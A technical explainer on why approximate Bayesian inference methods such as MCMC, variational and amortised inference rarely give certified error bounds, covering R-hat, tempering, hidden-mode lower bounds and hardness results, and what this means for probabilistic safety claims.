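# Why approximate Bayesian inference rarely comes with certified error bounds, and what that means for safety claims

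## What is approximate Bayesian inference, and what would a certified error bound be?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities using data. It starts from a generative model, which describes in terms of probabilities how hidden quantities (a disease, a fault, the angle of a throw) arise and how they produce what an observer can measure. Given a measurement, the method works backwards to calculate the probabilities of the hidden quantities. Outside small or specially structured models, nobody can do this calculation exactly, so statisticians and machine-learning researchers rely on approximate algorithms. These algorithms have a good practical record and extensive theory behind them, but they rarely provide a proven limit on the error in a particular answer.

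### Prior, likelihood, posterior and normalising constant

Suppose a machine has a fault on one day in ten. A sensor sounds an alarm on 80 per cent of days with a fault and 5 per cent of days without one. Today the alarm sounds.

The *prior* is the probability of each hidden state before the data come in, here 0.1 for a fault and 0.9 for none. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each state, here 0.8 for a fault and 0.05 for none. Multiplying them gives 0.08 for a fault and 0.045 for no fault. These numbers are in the right proportion, but they add up to 0.125 instead of 1. That total is the *normalising constant*, also called the evidence or the marginal likelihood. Dividing by it gives the *posterior*, the distribution of the hidden state given the data, which is 0.64 for a fault and 0.36 for none. In symbols, p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / Z, where θ is the hidden quantity,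 x is the data, and Z is the sum (or integral) of the numerator over every possible θ.

The numerator can be computed for one hidden state at a time, but Z is a sum over all of them. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) points out that for N yes-or-no quantities, this sum has 2^N terms. A factory with 100 machines whose faults depend on one another has about 1.3 × 10^30 joint states, and a computer adding a billion terms a second would need about forty trillion years to compute the sum. Even if Z were known, computing the posterior average of a quantity would in general require another sum of the same size.

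Cleverer algorithms exploit a model's structure, but complexity theory limits how far this can go. Computing a probability in a Bayesian network, a generative model expressed as a graph of dependencies, is a counting problem. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) places it among the #P-complete problems, which are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) credits Cooper with proving that exact inference is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby with proving that approximate inference is too. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a similar result for approximating the normalising constant, under a standard complexity assumption and a hypothesis about the structure of graphs. These worst-case results make it very unlikely that any one fast method has guaranteed accuracy on every model, but they don't rule out proving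 error bounds for a particular model.

### Four families of approximation

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the sum with a random walk that visits each hidden state in proportion to its posterior probability. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, which *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling* (2026) sets out step by step, the algorithm proposes a random move and divides prior times likelihood at the new point by the same product at the old one. With a symmetric proposal, the chain moves if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio. Z would divide both products, so it cancels. In the alarm case, a chain that always proposes the other state moves from "no fault" to "fault" every time and returns with probability 0.045/0.08, or 0.5625. In the long run it spends 64 per cent of its time at "fault", and the algorithm never has to compute Z, which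 is 0.125 here.

*Importance sampling* draws points from a convenient proposal distribution and gives each an importance weight equal to prior times likelihood, divided by the proposal's density at that point. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, so Z doesn't have to be computed. *Sequential Monte Carlo* carries a population of weighted points through a series of intermediate distributions, for instance as data arrive one by one, dropping points of low weight and copying points of high weight. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest using sequential Monte Carlo to learn a model of the world from data.

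*Variational inference* turns the problem into optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions, often bell curves, and a computer searches for the member closest to the posterior. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, explain that Z does not affect which member is chosen, because it enters the usual objective only as an added constant. The method is fast, but if no member of the family has the posterior's shape, further optimisation cannot remove the remaining error.

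*Amortised inference* does most of its computation in advance, by training a neural network on simulated data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulator that takes the angle of a throw, adds a random tailwind and measurement noise, and returns the distance. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a distance for each, and train the network to predict a distribution of angles from a distance. The trained network then returns an approximate posterior for any new distance in a single pass. At 13 metres, that posterior has two separate peaks, because a low throw and a high throw both land there but one at an intermediate angle does not. A peak separated from others by a region of low density is called a *mode*.

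### Three ways to measure the error

An error bound requires a way to measure the distance between the approximation and the true posterior. The choice of distance is important, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten options.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is 0.01, every probability computed from the approximation is within 0.01 of the exact value, and the average of a bounded quantity is off by at most 0.01 times that quantity's range. The bound is on absolute error, so an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.5 but as large as the probability itself when that probability is 0.01.

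*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of two densities, taken under the first of them. It measures how much log-probability one loses, on average, by using the second distribution when the first is correct. It is not symmetric. Variational inference usually takes the average under the approximation, which penalizes the approximation heavily for putting weight where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out part of the posterior. Even when the divergence is small, the summaries that people report, such as the variance, can be badly wrong. Huggins and colleagues construct pairs of single-humped distributions with a divergence below 0.12 in which the true variance exceeds the approximate one by an arbitrarily large factor.

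If two probability distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the *Wasserstein distance* between them is the least average distance the grains must move to turn one heap into the other. It has the same units as the quantity the distributions describe, and it bounds the errors in summaries. Huggins and colleagues prove that if the distance is at most ε, the two means differ by at most ε, and that the same holds for the standard deviations when the version based on squared distances is used.

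Either the total variation distance or the Wasserstein distance can shrink to zero while the other does not. If a distribution has all its probability at zero and we move a fraction 1/n of it to the point n, the total variation distance between the original and new distributions goes to zero as n grows, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Gibbs and Su take this example from Dudley. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (Madras and Sezer, 2010) gives an example of the reverse, using a density on the unit interval with an ever finer ripple. Its Wasserstein distance from the uniform density goes to zero, but its total variation distance stays at about 0.32.

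### What a certified error bound has to be

A certified error bound is an upper limit on the error of an answer that meets four requirements. The user can compute it. It holds for the finite run that was performed, not just asymptotically. It applies to the model and data in use, not just to a simpler class of models that resemble this one. And it rests on conditions that someone has checked.

In *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) compute such bounds for probabilistic programs, which are generative models written as computer code. Their tool, GuBPI, replaces each random draw with an interval and carries the intervals through the program's arithmetic. This gives lower and upper bounds on the weight (prior times likelihood) of every range of outcomes, and therefore on Z and the posterior. For example, in the alarm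 case, if the weight of "fault" lies between 0.078 and 0.082, and that of "no fault" between 0.044 and 0.046, then the posterior probability of a fault is at least 0.078/(0.078 + 0.046) = 0.629 and at most 0.082/(0.082 + 0.044) = 0.651.

Beutner and colleagues applied the tool to a problem about a lost pedestrian, who starts somewhere within 3 km of home and walks random stretches of up to 1 km in either direction. On arriving home, the pedestrian finds that a step counter reads 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where the walk began. Importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows gradients, gave different posteriors, and without certified bounds a user had no way to tell which to believe. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo output was wrong, because it fell outside the bounds. The importance sampling output fell inside them, so it could be correct.

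GuBPI is hard to scale because it has to consider exponentially many paths through a program and performs poorly on models with many dimensions. Its developers recommend it mainly for testing inference software on small cases. A later paper, *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023), reports comparable or tighter bounds in less time. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, bound averages and tails as well as single probabilities, though only for discrete programs, and they acknowledge that scalability remains a general problem.

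An error bound is certified only if its conditions have been checked. Li, Nguyen and Lu (2026), in *Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty*, study posteriors over very large finite sets of statistical models. They keep a few groups of models, discard the rest and rescale the remaining probabilities. The total variation distance between the result and the full posterior is exactly the probability they discarded. They don't know that probability, so they bound it from samples, and their guarantee holds only if the bounds on each group are valid. To make them valid, they limit how large the importance weights can be and divide a fixed total failure probability among all the sampling runs, so that every bound holds at once with a stated probability. An error bound with a proved chance of failure can still be certified, but one that relies on an unchecked limit on the weights cannot.

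### What users usually have instead

Most of the theory behind approximate inference consists of asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the error vanishes with unlimited computation. A well-built Markov chain converges to the posterior in total variation from any starting point. Building such a chain is not especially hard, according to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026), but making it converge quickly is. Sequential Monte Carlo converges as the number of points grows. A trained network approaches the true posterior as the number of simulations goes to infinity, provided that the network is flexible enough and the training score is of the right kind, as *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) specifies. These guarantees don't give the size of the error after a finite amount of computation, and every chain that anyone runs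 is finite, as *A Short Review of Ergodicity and Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2021) observes.

Some theorems also give the rate of convergence, but with unknown constants. A chain is *geometrically ergodic* if its total variation distance from the posterior after n steps is at most M·t^n, for some t below 1 and some M that depends on the starting point. If M is 10 and t is 0.9, the error falls below 0.01 after 66 steps, but a chain with t equal to 0.999999 is also geometrically ergodic and may need almost seven million. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, an article on how many digits of an estimate deserve trust, says that finding the two constants is often quite difficult in realistic settings, and *The Random Walk Metropolis* (2010) says that geometric ergodicity is usually a purely qualitative property for that reason. Geometric ergodicity does not even ensure a usable sampler. In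 the "Witch's Hat" example of *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, a short interval holds about half of the probability, and a geometrically ergodic chain still behaves badly. Madras and Sezer wanted a bound written as an explicit function of the starting point and the number of steps, which would make it computable, but in 2010 they found rigorous results of this kind scarce for realistic problems.

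In practice, users therefore rely on diagnostics, which are statistics computed from the output that tend to look unusual when a run has gone wrong. A failed diagnostic is evidence of a problem, but a passed one doesn't rule out faults that leave no trace in the output. In the pedestrian puzzle, the disagreement between the two algorithms revealed a problem, but they would have agreed if both had made the same mistake.

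### Inference error, wrong models and bugs

*Inference error* is the gap between the computed answer and the exact posterior of the model as written. Inference can be exact even when the model is wrong. If the sensor in the alarm case really gives false alarms on 20 per cent of fault-free days, the probability of a fault is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Exact inference on the original model still returns 0.64, with an inference error of zero. Statisticians call this mismatch between model and reality misspecification, and a bound on inference error does not limit it. The two problems can occur together in trained networks. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) warns that these networks' estimates can be highly inaccurate when the model is misspecified or when simulations are few.

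Bugs in inference software can also produce wrong answers. The bad answer to the pedestrian puzzle came from Pyro, a widely used inference library, and Zaiser and colleagues report that the cause was an undocumented assumption. The code appears to assume that every run of a program makes the same number of random draws, but in the pedestrian puzzle that number varies with the length of the walk. Limits computed independently of the sampler, like GuBPI's, can expose this kind of fault. A convergence theorem cannot, because it applies to the algorithm rather than the code that implements it.

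### The two-mode example

Suppose, for example, that the hidden quantity is a single number with posterior 0.99 N(0,1) + 0.01 N(20,1), where N(m,1) is the bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1. A proposed action is harmless if the number is near 0 and harmful if it is near 20. Now suppose that an algorithm has found only the large mode, near 0, and returns N(0,1).

Total variation distance equals 1 minus the area that lies under both densities. That area includes all of the 0.99 and almost none of the remaining 0.01, because bell curves 20 units apart barely overlap. The distance is therefore 0.01, to more than twenty decimal places. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2, because one hundredth of the mass has to move 20 units, and the error in the mean is also 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.01 when the average is taken under the approximation and about 1.94 when it is taken under the true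 posterior.

N(0,1) is an excellent approximation by the total variation standard, but it gives the region of harm, values above 10, a probability of about 8 × 10^-24, while the true posterior gives it 0.01. Someone who permits an action only when the probability of harm is below one in a thousand would refuse this one using the true posterior and allow it using the approximation.

A certified bound would change that decision. If the total variation distance were proved to be at most 0.01, the user could add 0.01 to the computed probability and conclude that the probability of harm is at most about 1 per cent. This upper bound exceeds the one-in-a-thousand limit, so the action would not go ahead.

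## How can a Markov chain look converged when it has missed part of the posterior?

Markov chain Monte Carlo gives the right answer if it runs long enough, but for some posteriors that would take longer than any computer could manage. Until then, a chain can stay inside one mode and produce draws that look like a good sample from a simpler posterior. Statisticians guard against this by running several chains and comparing them. The comparison exposes the problem if the chains settle in different modes, but not if they all sample the same region and miss the rest.

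### How Metropolis-Hastings works

The chain in the alarm case used a symmetric proposal, so it could accept or reject each move by comparing prior times likelihood at the two points. The general rule also corrects for asymmetric proposals, where a move can be more or less likely to be proposed than its reverse. In the steps below, π is the target density and p(w, z) is the density with which the algorithm proposes z from the current point w.

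1. Draw a proposed point z from p(w, ·).
2. Compute ρ = min{1, π(z)p(z, w) / (π(w)p(w, z))}.
3. Move to z with probability ρ. Otherwise stay at w and record w again.

The long-run averages are right because once the chain's position has distribution π, it keeps that distribution. Probability then flows from w to z at rate π(w)p(w, z)ρ, which equals the smaller of π(w)p(w, z) and π(z)p(z, w). Swapping w and z leaves that quantity unchanged, so equal amounts flow in each direction. In the alarm case, the flow from "no fault" to "fault" is 0.36 × 1, and the flow back is 0.64 × 0.5625, which is also 0.36.

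If the chain can also reach every region of positive probability and doesn't cycle, its distribution approaches π from almost any starting point. The speed depends on a number between 0 and 1 called the *spectral gap*. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) states that, for reversible chains that satisfy some mild technical conditions, 1 minus the gap can serve as t in the geometric bound M·t^n.

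### Why a chain can stay in one mode

Suppose a chain samples from the two-mode example, 0.99 N(0,1) + 0.01 N(20,1), drawing each proposal uniformly from within 1 unit of the current point. The density between the modes is lowest near 10.2, where it is about 4 × 10^-23 of its height at zero. To cross, the chain has to accept a series of moves to less and less probable points. It accepts a proposed step from 5 to 6 about 4 times in 1,000 and one from 9 to 10 about 7 times in 100,000, but it accepts every proposed step back towards zero. A chain that starts near zero needs at least 5 × 10^22 steps on average to cross, which would take more than a million years at a billion steps a second.

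The chain settles quickly within one mode but takes a very long time to move to another, which is called *metastability*. This time grows roughly exponentially with the depth of the valley between the modes, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the density at the peak to the density at the valley's lowest point. If the small mode were at 10 instead of 20, the depth would fall from 52 to about 14, and the move would take roughly ten million steps.

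This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the chain does converge geometrically, but far too slowly to be useful. *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (2009), a companion paper by Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, uses the fact that the spectral gap cannot exceed the rate of flow between two regions divided by the product of their probabilities. Here that limit is about 2 × 10^-21.

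Occasionally proposing a jump of exactly 20 units to the left or right would solve the problem. From near zero, the chain would accept one rightward jump in 99 on average, and from near 20 it would accept every leftward jump, which produces the correct weights of 0.99 and 0.01. But to choose a jump of 20 units, the user has to know where the other mode is.

### R-hat and effective sample size

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Gibbs Sampler Gives False Sense of Security*, argued that judging convergence from a single chain is risky, and recommended running several independent chains. Geyer (1992), in *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, argued instead for one long run. A longer run helps when a chain is moving slowly through a region it can reach. In the two-mode example, neither one run of 40,000 steps nor four of 10,000 would cross the valley, but the four chains can start in different places.

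The usual summary of the comparison is R-hat. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, set out the current version. The user cuts each chain in half, to catch chains that are still drifting, and treats the halves as M separate chains of N draws. The calculation then uses

- W, the average of the variances within the chains;
- B = N/(M − 1) × the sum of squared differences between each chain's mean and the overall mean;
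- V = ((N − 1)/N)W + B/N, an estimate of the posterior variance;
- R-hat = √(V/W).

If the chains agree, B/N is small and R-hat is close to 1. Rank normalisation replaces each draw with its rank among all the draws, then replaces that rank with the value a draw of that rank would have in a sample from a normal distribution. A *folded* version does the same with each draw's distance from the median, and the user reports the larger of the two R-hat values.

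Vehtari and colleagues added these steps because the older statistic missed simple faults. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one with a third of the variance of the others. The old R-hat stayed well below 1.1, the usual limit at the time, in all 1,000 repetitions. It also missed a chain shifted by two units when the target had infinite variance. The new version detects both faults. Vehtari and colleagues also lowered the limit to 1.01, because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge.

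*Effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. Successive draws from a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them usually give a less precise average than 1,000 independent ones. If ρ_t is the correlation between draws t steps apart, the effective sample size for M chains of N draws each is MN / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + …)). The standard error of an estimated mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and an effective sample size above 400.

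Suppose four chains start near zero in the two-mode example and take 10,000 steps each. R-hat is about 1.002 and the effective sample size is about 2,500, so the run passes both tests. The estimated mean is close to 0, with a standard error of 0.02, but the true mean is 0.2, ten standard errors away. No draw exceeds 10, so the estimated probability of harm is zero. A cautious user might allow for sampling error and calculate, from 2,500 effective draws with no harmful case, that the probability is below about 0.12 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the true probability is 1 per cent. The standard error covers only the randomness of draws within the region that the chains visited.

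### What agreement between chains can show

If one of the four chains had started near 20, it would have stayed there. Plain R-hat would be about 9.3 and rank-normalised R-hat about 1.5, both far above the limit. The effective sample size would also drop sharply. Vehtari and colleagues note that it is close to the number of modes found when chains are stuck in separate modes.

*Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), a guide to a statistics package, describes different chains stuck in different modes as the concerning case. The user can at least detect this failure. Chains with the same target must eventually produce the same distribution, so if they differ by more than sampling noise, at least one of them has not converged. But agreement between chains doesn't show that they have converged, because they also agree when they have all explored the same part of the posterior and missed the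 rest.

In the two-mode example, if we ran the four chains on N(0,1) alone with the same random numbers, they would produce the same 40,000 draws, except with a probability of around 10^-18. Any statistic calculated from those draws would therefore have the same value whether or not the small mode existed. Woodard and colleagues point out more generally that diagnostics based on a chain's history cannot detect undiscovered modes without specialised knowledge of the distribution.

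### Spreading out the starting points

Gelman and Rubin's remedy was to start the chains from an *overdispersed* distribution, one more spread out than the posterior. In *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, they suggest a Cauchy distribution (a bell-like curve with very heavy tails) centred near the posterior mode, with its scale taken from the curvature there.

In the two-mode example, a user who has found the large mode would draw starting points from a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 1. About 3 per cent of these draws lie above 10.2, where a chain would drift towards the small mode. Four chains would have roughly a 12 per cent chance of including at least one such start, and a 90 per cent chance would require 74 chains. Running that many is practical in one dimension. In ten dimensions, if a mode attracts chains from only a tenth of the starting range in each direction, only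 one start in ten billion would lead to it. Woodard and colleagues warn that Gelman and Rubin's diagnostic works very poorly when some modes attract chains from a much smaller region than others do.

Even if the chains find every mode, they don't give the modes the right weights. With starting points spread evenly between −10 and 30, about half the chains would settle near 20. Pooling their draws would give a probability of harm of about 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. R-hat would show the disagreement, but the user would need another method to estimate the weights.

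### Tempering: when it helps and when it doesn't

*Tempering* makes the valleys shallower by raising the target density to a power β between 0 and 1, called the inverse temperature. At β = 1 the target is unchanged, and as β falls the density flattens. In the two-mode example with β = 0.02, the lowest point of the valley is about a third as high as the peak, so a chain crosses easily. It also spends nearly half its time on the side of the small mode.

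*Parallel tempering* runs one chain at each of a series of temperatures and occasionally proposes swapping the positions of two neighbouring chains. If the hotter chain's position has the higher target density, the swap always goes ahead. Otherwise, it goes ahead with probability equal to the ratio of the lower density to the higher, raised to the difference in β. Swaps let the coldest chain receive points from the far side of the valley, and this acceptance rule keeps its long-run distribution equal to the posterior. *Simulated tempering* uses a single chain that changes its own temperature.

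Woodard and colleagues prove that both methods mix quickly if four conditions hold:

- a chain moves quickly within each mode;
- the hottest chain moves quickly between modes;
- neighbouring temperatures have distributions that overlap enough for swaps to succeed;
- no mode loses too much of its probability when the target is heated.

"Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Tempering converges quickly on mixtures of bell curves with equal widths, even if their weights differ, so it suits the two-mode example. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) extends such results, with computation that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. But these proofs don't provide a usable stopping rule. With two modes and ten temperatures, Woodard and colleagues' lower bound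 on the gap for parallel tempering would be only about 3 × 10^-9 even if all four conditions held perfectly.

The condition on lost probability is the one that can fail without warning. Heating shifts probability towards regions with a large volume, so a tall, narrow peak loses probability to a wide one. The companion paper uses the example of an equal mixture of two bell curves in 35 dimensions, with standard deviations of 6 and 5. The narrower curve's side of the space holds about half the probability at β = 1, but only about 4 per cent at β = 0.5 and 0.2 per cent as β approaches zero. If the narrow curve were half as wide as the other, its share near β = 0 would be about 3 × 10^-11. The hot chains can cross the valley between the peaks but almost never find the narrow one, and the cold chains, which would give it its proper weight, cannot reach it. Woodard and colleagues prove that for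 such mixtures the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the dimension, whatever temperatures the user picks.

Users of tempering usually check that swaps succeed often and that the standard diagnostics look normal. Woodard and colleagues show that swaps can succeed often even when the chain has missed a narrow peak. They suspect that sampling a distribution with very narrow peaks in unknown places is NP-complete. If so, the difficulty would come from the problem itself rather than from tempering in particular.

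### The convergence graph

A high R-hat doesn't show how the chains disagree. They might have split between two modes, one chain might be stuck, or all of them might be mixing poorly. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) separates these cases by calculating R-hat for every pair of chains. Each chain is a dot, and two dots are joined if the pair's R-hat is below a limit, by default 1.05. Chains exploring the same mode form a connected group, and a chain that agrees with no other is left unconnected.

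Gu and colleagues tested the method with eight chains of 1,000 draws each, after a warm-up of the same length. On a target with two equal modes, R-hat across all the chains was 5.7, and the graph split them into groups of five and three. They then fitted a single line to data generated from two lines. R-hat ranged from 26 to 45 for the parameters that differed between the lines, and the averages within each group were close to the true values.

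The last test used measurements of the drug remifentanil from 65 people. The model has two interchangeable compartments, so swapping their exchange rates leaves its predictions unchanged. R-hat was between 8 and 18 for the four exchange rates, and the graph showed two groups of chains with the rates swapped between them. A user looking only at R-hat might have discarded a run in which every chain had sampled its own mode well.

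The graph therefore improves on R-hat when the chains disagree, but it adds little when they agree, because it is built from the same comparisons. Four chains near zero in the two-mode example would form one connected group, and Gu and colleagues say this could mean either that the chains have explored the whole posterior or that they have explored only one mode. Their proof that groups correspond to modes covers only the modes that chains have visited. Confirming every mode takes at least two chains per mode, and usually many more. If eight chains fall at random into four equally likely modes, on average about one chain will be alone in its mode. Gu and colleagues also caution against reading the size of a group as the probability of its mode. The five-to-three split, for example, came from a target whose modes had equal weight.

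Several other recent diagnostics also compare chains. R* trains a classifier to predict which chain a draw came from. If the chains agree, the classifier should do no better than chance. Another version of R-hat compares the chains at every quantile, and cluster-based methods group the chains by the values they sampled. These diagnostics are more sensitive to differences between chains, but in the two-mode example there are no differences to detect.

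### Chains that agreed on a wrong answer

Biologists use MCMC to reconstruct evolutionary trees. Whidden and Matsen (2015), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, found separated peaks in the posteriors from real data sets.

Marshall (2010), in *Cryptic Failure of Partitioned Bayesian Phylogenetic Analyses*, documented chains that agreed on a wrong answer. The analyses used MrBayes, a popular program, on routine genetic data divided into parts that evolve at different rates. Some runs were trapped among trees with unrealistically long branches for hundreds of millions of steps, many times the length of most published analyses. With some data sets, pairs of runs from different starting trees repeatedly reached the same wrong solution and passed the usual tests, including R-hat (reported in MrBayes under its older name, the potential scale reduction factor). Marshall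 gave six examples from the literature.

The starting points probably explain why comparing the runs didn't help. *The phylogeography of Indoplanorbis exustus*, a study of an Asian freshwater snail, notes that the program's default starting trees often had relatively long branches, which could draw a chain towards the wrong solution early on. Two such trees can differ in shape and still both have branches that are too long, so runs started from them could agree on the same wrong solution.

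In protein-coding genes, the third position of each three-letter codon usually evolves fastest. The trapped runs contradicted this, which revealed the error. Marshall says that in these situations the failure can be recognised only from such prior knowledge. The error appeared to affect the tree's shape only subtly, so it might have mattered little to a biologist interested only in which species are related. But estimates of the amount of evolution along the branches would have been badly wrong.

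It is hard to say how common such cases are. Harrington, Wishingrad and Thomson (2020), in *Properties of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Performance across Many Empirical Alignments*, examined diagnostics from more than 18,000 analyses of real data, many of which appeared to perform well. Comparing tree shapes between independent chains was the check most likely to detect a failure. But such a survey counts only the failures that some diagnostic detects, so it would have counted Marshall's paired runs as successes.

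## Could a better test certify convergence?

A better statistic than R-hat would still miss a mode that no chain has visited, because an algorithm can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the possible points and gets no information about the rest.

### The hidden-region argument

If the hidden quantity has 20 dimensions, dividing each axis into ten intervals makes 10^20 cells. A computer that evaluates the product of the prior and likelihood a billion times a second would need about 3,000 years to try one point in each cell.

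Two targets can differ in a way that a run will almost certainly miss. The first is flat, with the same density everywhere. The second is identical except in one cell, picked at random, where the density is 10^18 times higher, so this cell holds about 1 per cent of the probability. A run that evaluates a trillion points has at most one chance in 100 million of trying the heavy cell. If it misses, it gets the same values from both targets, and so does everything calculated from those values, including the draws, R-hat, the meeting times of coupled chains, and any future diagnostic. A test that certifies the run on the flat target will therefore almost always certify it on the other, where the run has missed 1 per cent of the probability.

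Mathé and Novak, in *Simple Monte Carlo and the Metropolis Algorithm*, prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of algorithms that estimate the average of a function with values between −1 and 1, when the highest density is up to C times the lowest. Answering zero without any computation gives an error of at most 1. For C = 10^20, which they regard as realistic, even 10^15 evaluations cannot bring the worst-case error below 0.7.

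The proof divides the space into 2 × 10^15 equal cells, twice the number of evaluations. One random cell is 10^20 times as dense as the others and holds nearly all the probability. The function is +1 or −1 in that cell, with equal chance, and 0 elsewhere. Any algorithm misses the cell at least half the time, and its evaluations then give no information about the sign. The mean squared error is therefore at least about 1/2, so the root mean squared error is at least about 0.707. For targets this unrestricted, drawing points at random and weighting them is close to optimal, so a more sophisticated Markov chain would not help much.

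### Smooth densities can hide regions too

Most models don't have cells with vertical walls, but smoothness alone is not enough to solve the problem. A smooth peak has sloping sides, which might let an algorithm that follows gradients find it from further away. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (He and Zhang, 2025) shows that even an algorithm that can query both the density and its gradient needs at least (LM/(dε))^Ω(d) queries to get within total variation distance ε of every smooth target. Here L limits how fast the gradient of the log density can change, M limits the average squared distance from the origin, d is the number of dimensions, and the exponent Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d. The paper also gives an algorithm whose number of queries has the same form, so the bound can be improved only in the constant in the exponent.

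The construction surrounds a bell curve with a low plateau and packs the plateau with non-overlapping balls. In one ball, the density rises smoothly, giving the ball extra probability equal to several times ε. The rest of the plateau is flat, so gradients there don't point towards the raised ball. The number of balls that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

A standard bell curve has LM/d = 1. For 20 dimensions and ε = 0.01, He and Zhang's explicit formula gives less than one query, so it rules nothing out. If the target can spread ten times as far with features just as sharp, LM/d is 100 and the formula gives about 10^14 queries. This figure is rough because the proof absorbs some constant factors into L and M.

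Stronger assumptions about the target can remove the need for exponentially many queries. A *strongly log-concave* density has a logarithm that curves downwards at some minimum rate everywhere, so it has only one peak. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, report that when the curvature varies by at most a factor of two, the fastest known method needs a number of queries that grows more slowly than any power of d, if it is given the location of the peak. They prove that the number must still grow faster than any power of the logarithm of d.

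Zhou and Suzuki also study a weaker assumption, the log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that a random process following the gradient converges exponentially fast. The difficulty of sampling under this assumption depends on κ, which is L divided by the constant in the inequality. κ is very large when deep valleys separate the modes. They prove that any sampler needs a number of queries at least proportional to κ, even if it is given the location of the peak and starts from a distribution whose density is nowhere more than four times the target's. Their proof uses targets with a constant fraction of the probability hidden in narrow cones of directions.

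*Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method for some targets that aren't log-concave, assuming an extra smoothness condition common in research on diffusion models. One such condition requires the density to stay smooth as noise gradually blurs it, and He and Zhang construct smooth targets that violate it. To get a certificate from such a theorem, a user would have to prove that the condition holds for their model.

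### Reading the model's code

The hidden-region argument assumes that the algorithm can only evaluate the density and its gradients at chosen points. A user normally has the program that computes the density, and a test could analyse that program, as GuBPI does. The argument doesn't apply to such a test, but the test is still limited by the computational hardness of inference.

Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) that Cooper's 1990 proof for exact inference relies on the fact that a Bayesian network can encode any logical formula. A fast inference method that worked on every network would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any given formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. Nobody knows a fast method for that problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

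A small example shows why Dagum and Luby's 1993 result extends this to approximate answers. Each variable in a formula gets its own fair coin, and one more fair coin acts as a switch. If the switch lands heads, a bell rings when the other coins satisfy the formula. If it lands tails, the bell rings only when all the other coins land heads. Given that the bell rings and the formula has k solutions, the posterior probability that the switch landed heads is k/(k + 1). This is 0 if there are no solutions and at least 1/2 otherwise, so a method with a guaranteed error below 0.25 would reveal whether the formula has a solution.

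The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* gives the general result that guaranteeing any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. An error of 0.5 is trivial to guarantee, because one can always answer 0.5. Huggins adds that, under a standard assumption, randomised algorithms, including MCMC, can't efficiently guarantee an error below 0.5 either.

The bell's strict rule matters for the proof. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness result covers networks whose conditional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to 0. They found an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. Huggins describes the condition using the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that each value can have, depending on the states of the variables that influence it. The algorithm is efficient if the largest such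 ratio grows no faster than a power of the network's size. In the alarm case that ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, but for the bell it is infinite.

### Testing a chain whose rules are known

A narrower task is to decide whether a given Markov chain has converged. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel showed that complexity theory limits this too, according to Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*.

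In this setting, the tester receives the chain as a circuit that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state. A small circuit can describe a chain with an enormous number of states. The tester must answer "yes" if the chain is within total variation distance 1/4 − δ of its target after t steps, and "no" if it is more than 1/4 + δ away after ct steps, where c is at least 1. Either answer is acceptable between these cases, so the test can be imprecise about both time and distance. In two of the three versions, the tester also receives a correct upper bound on the mixing time that is only polynomial in the size of the problem.

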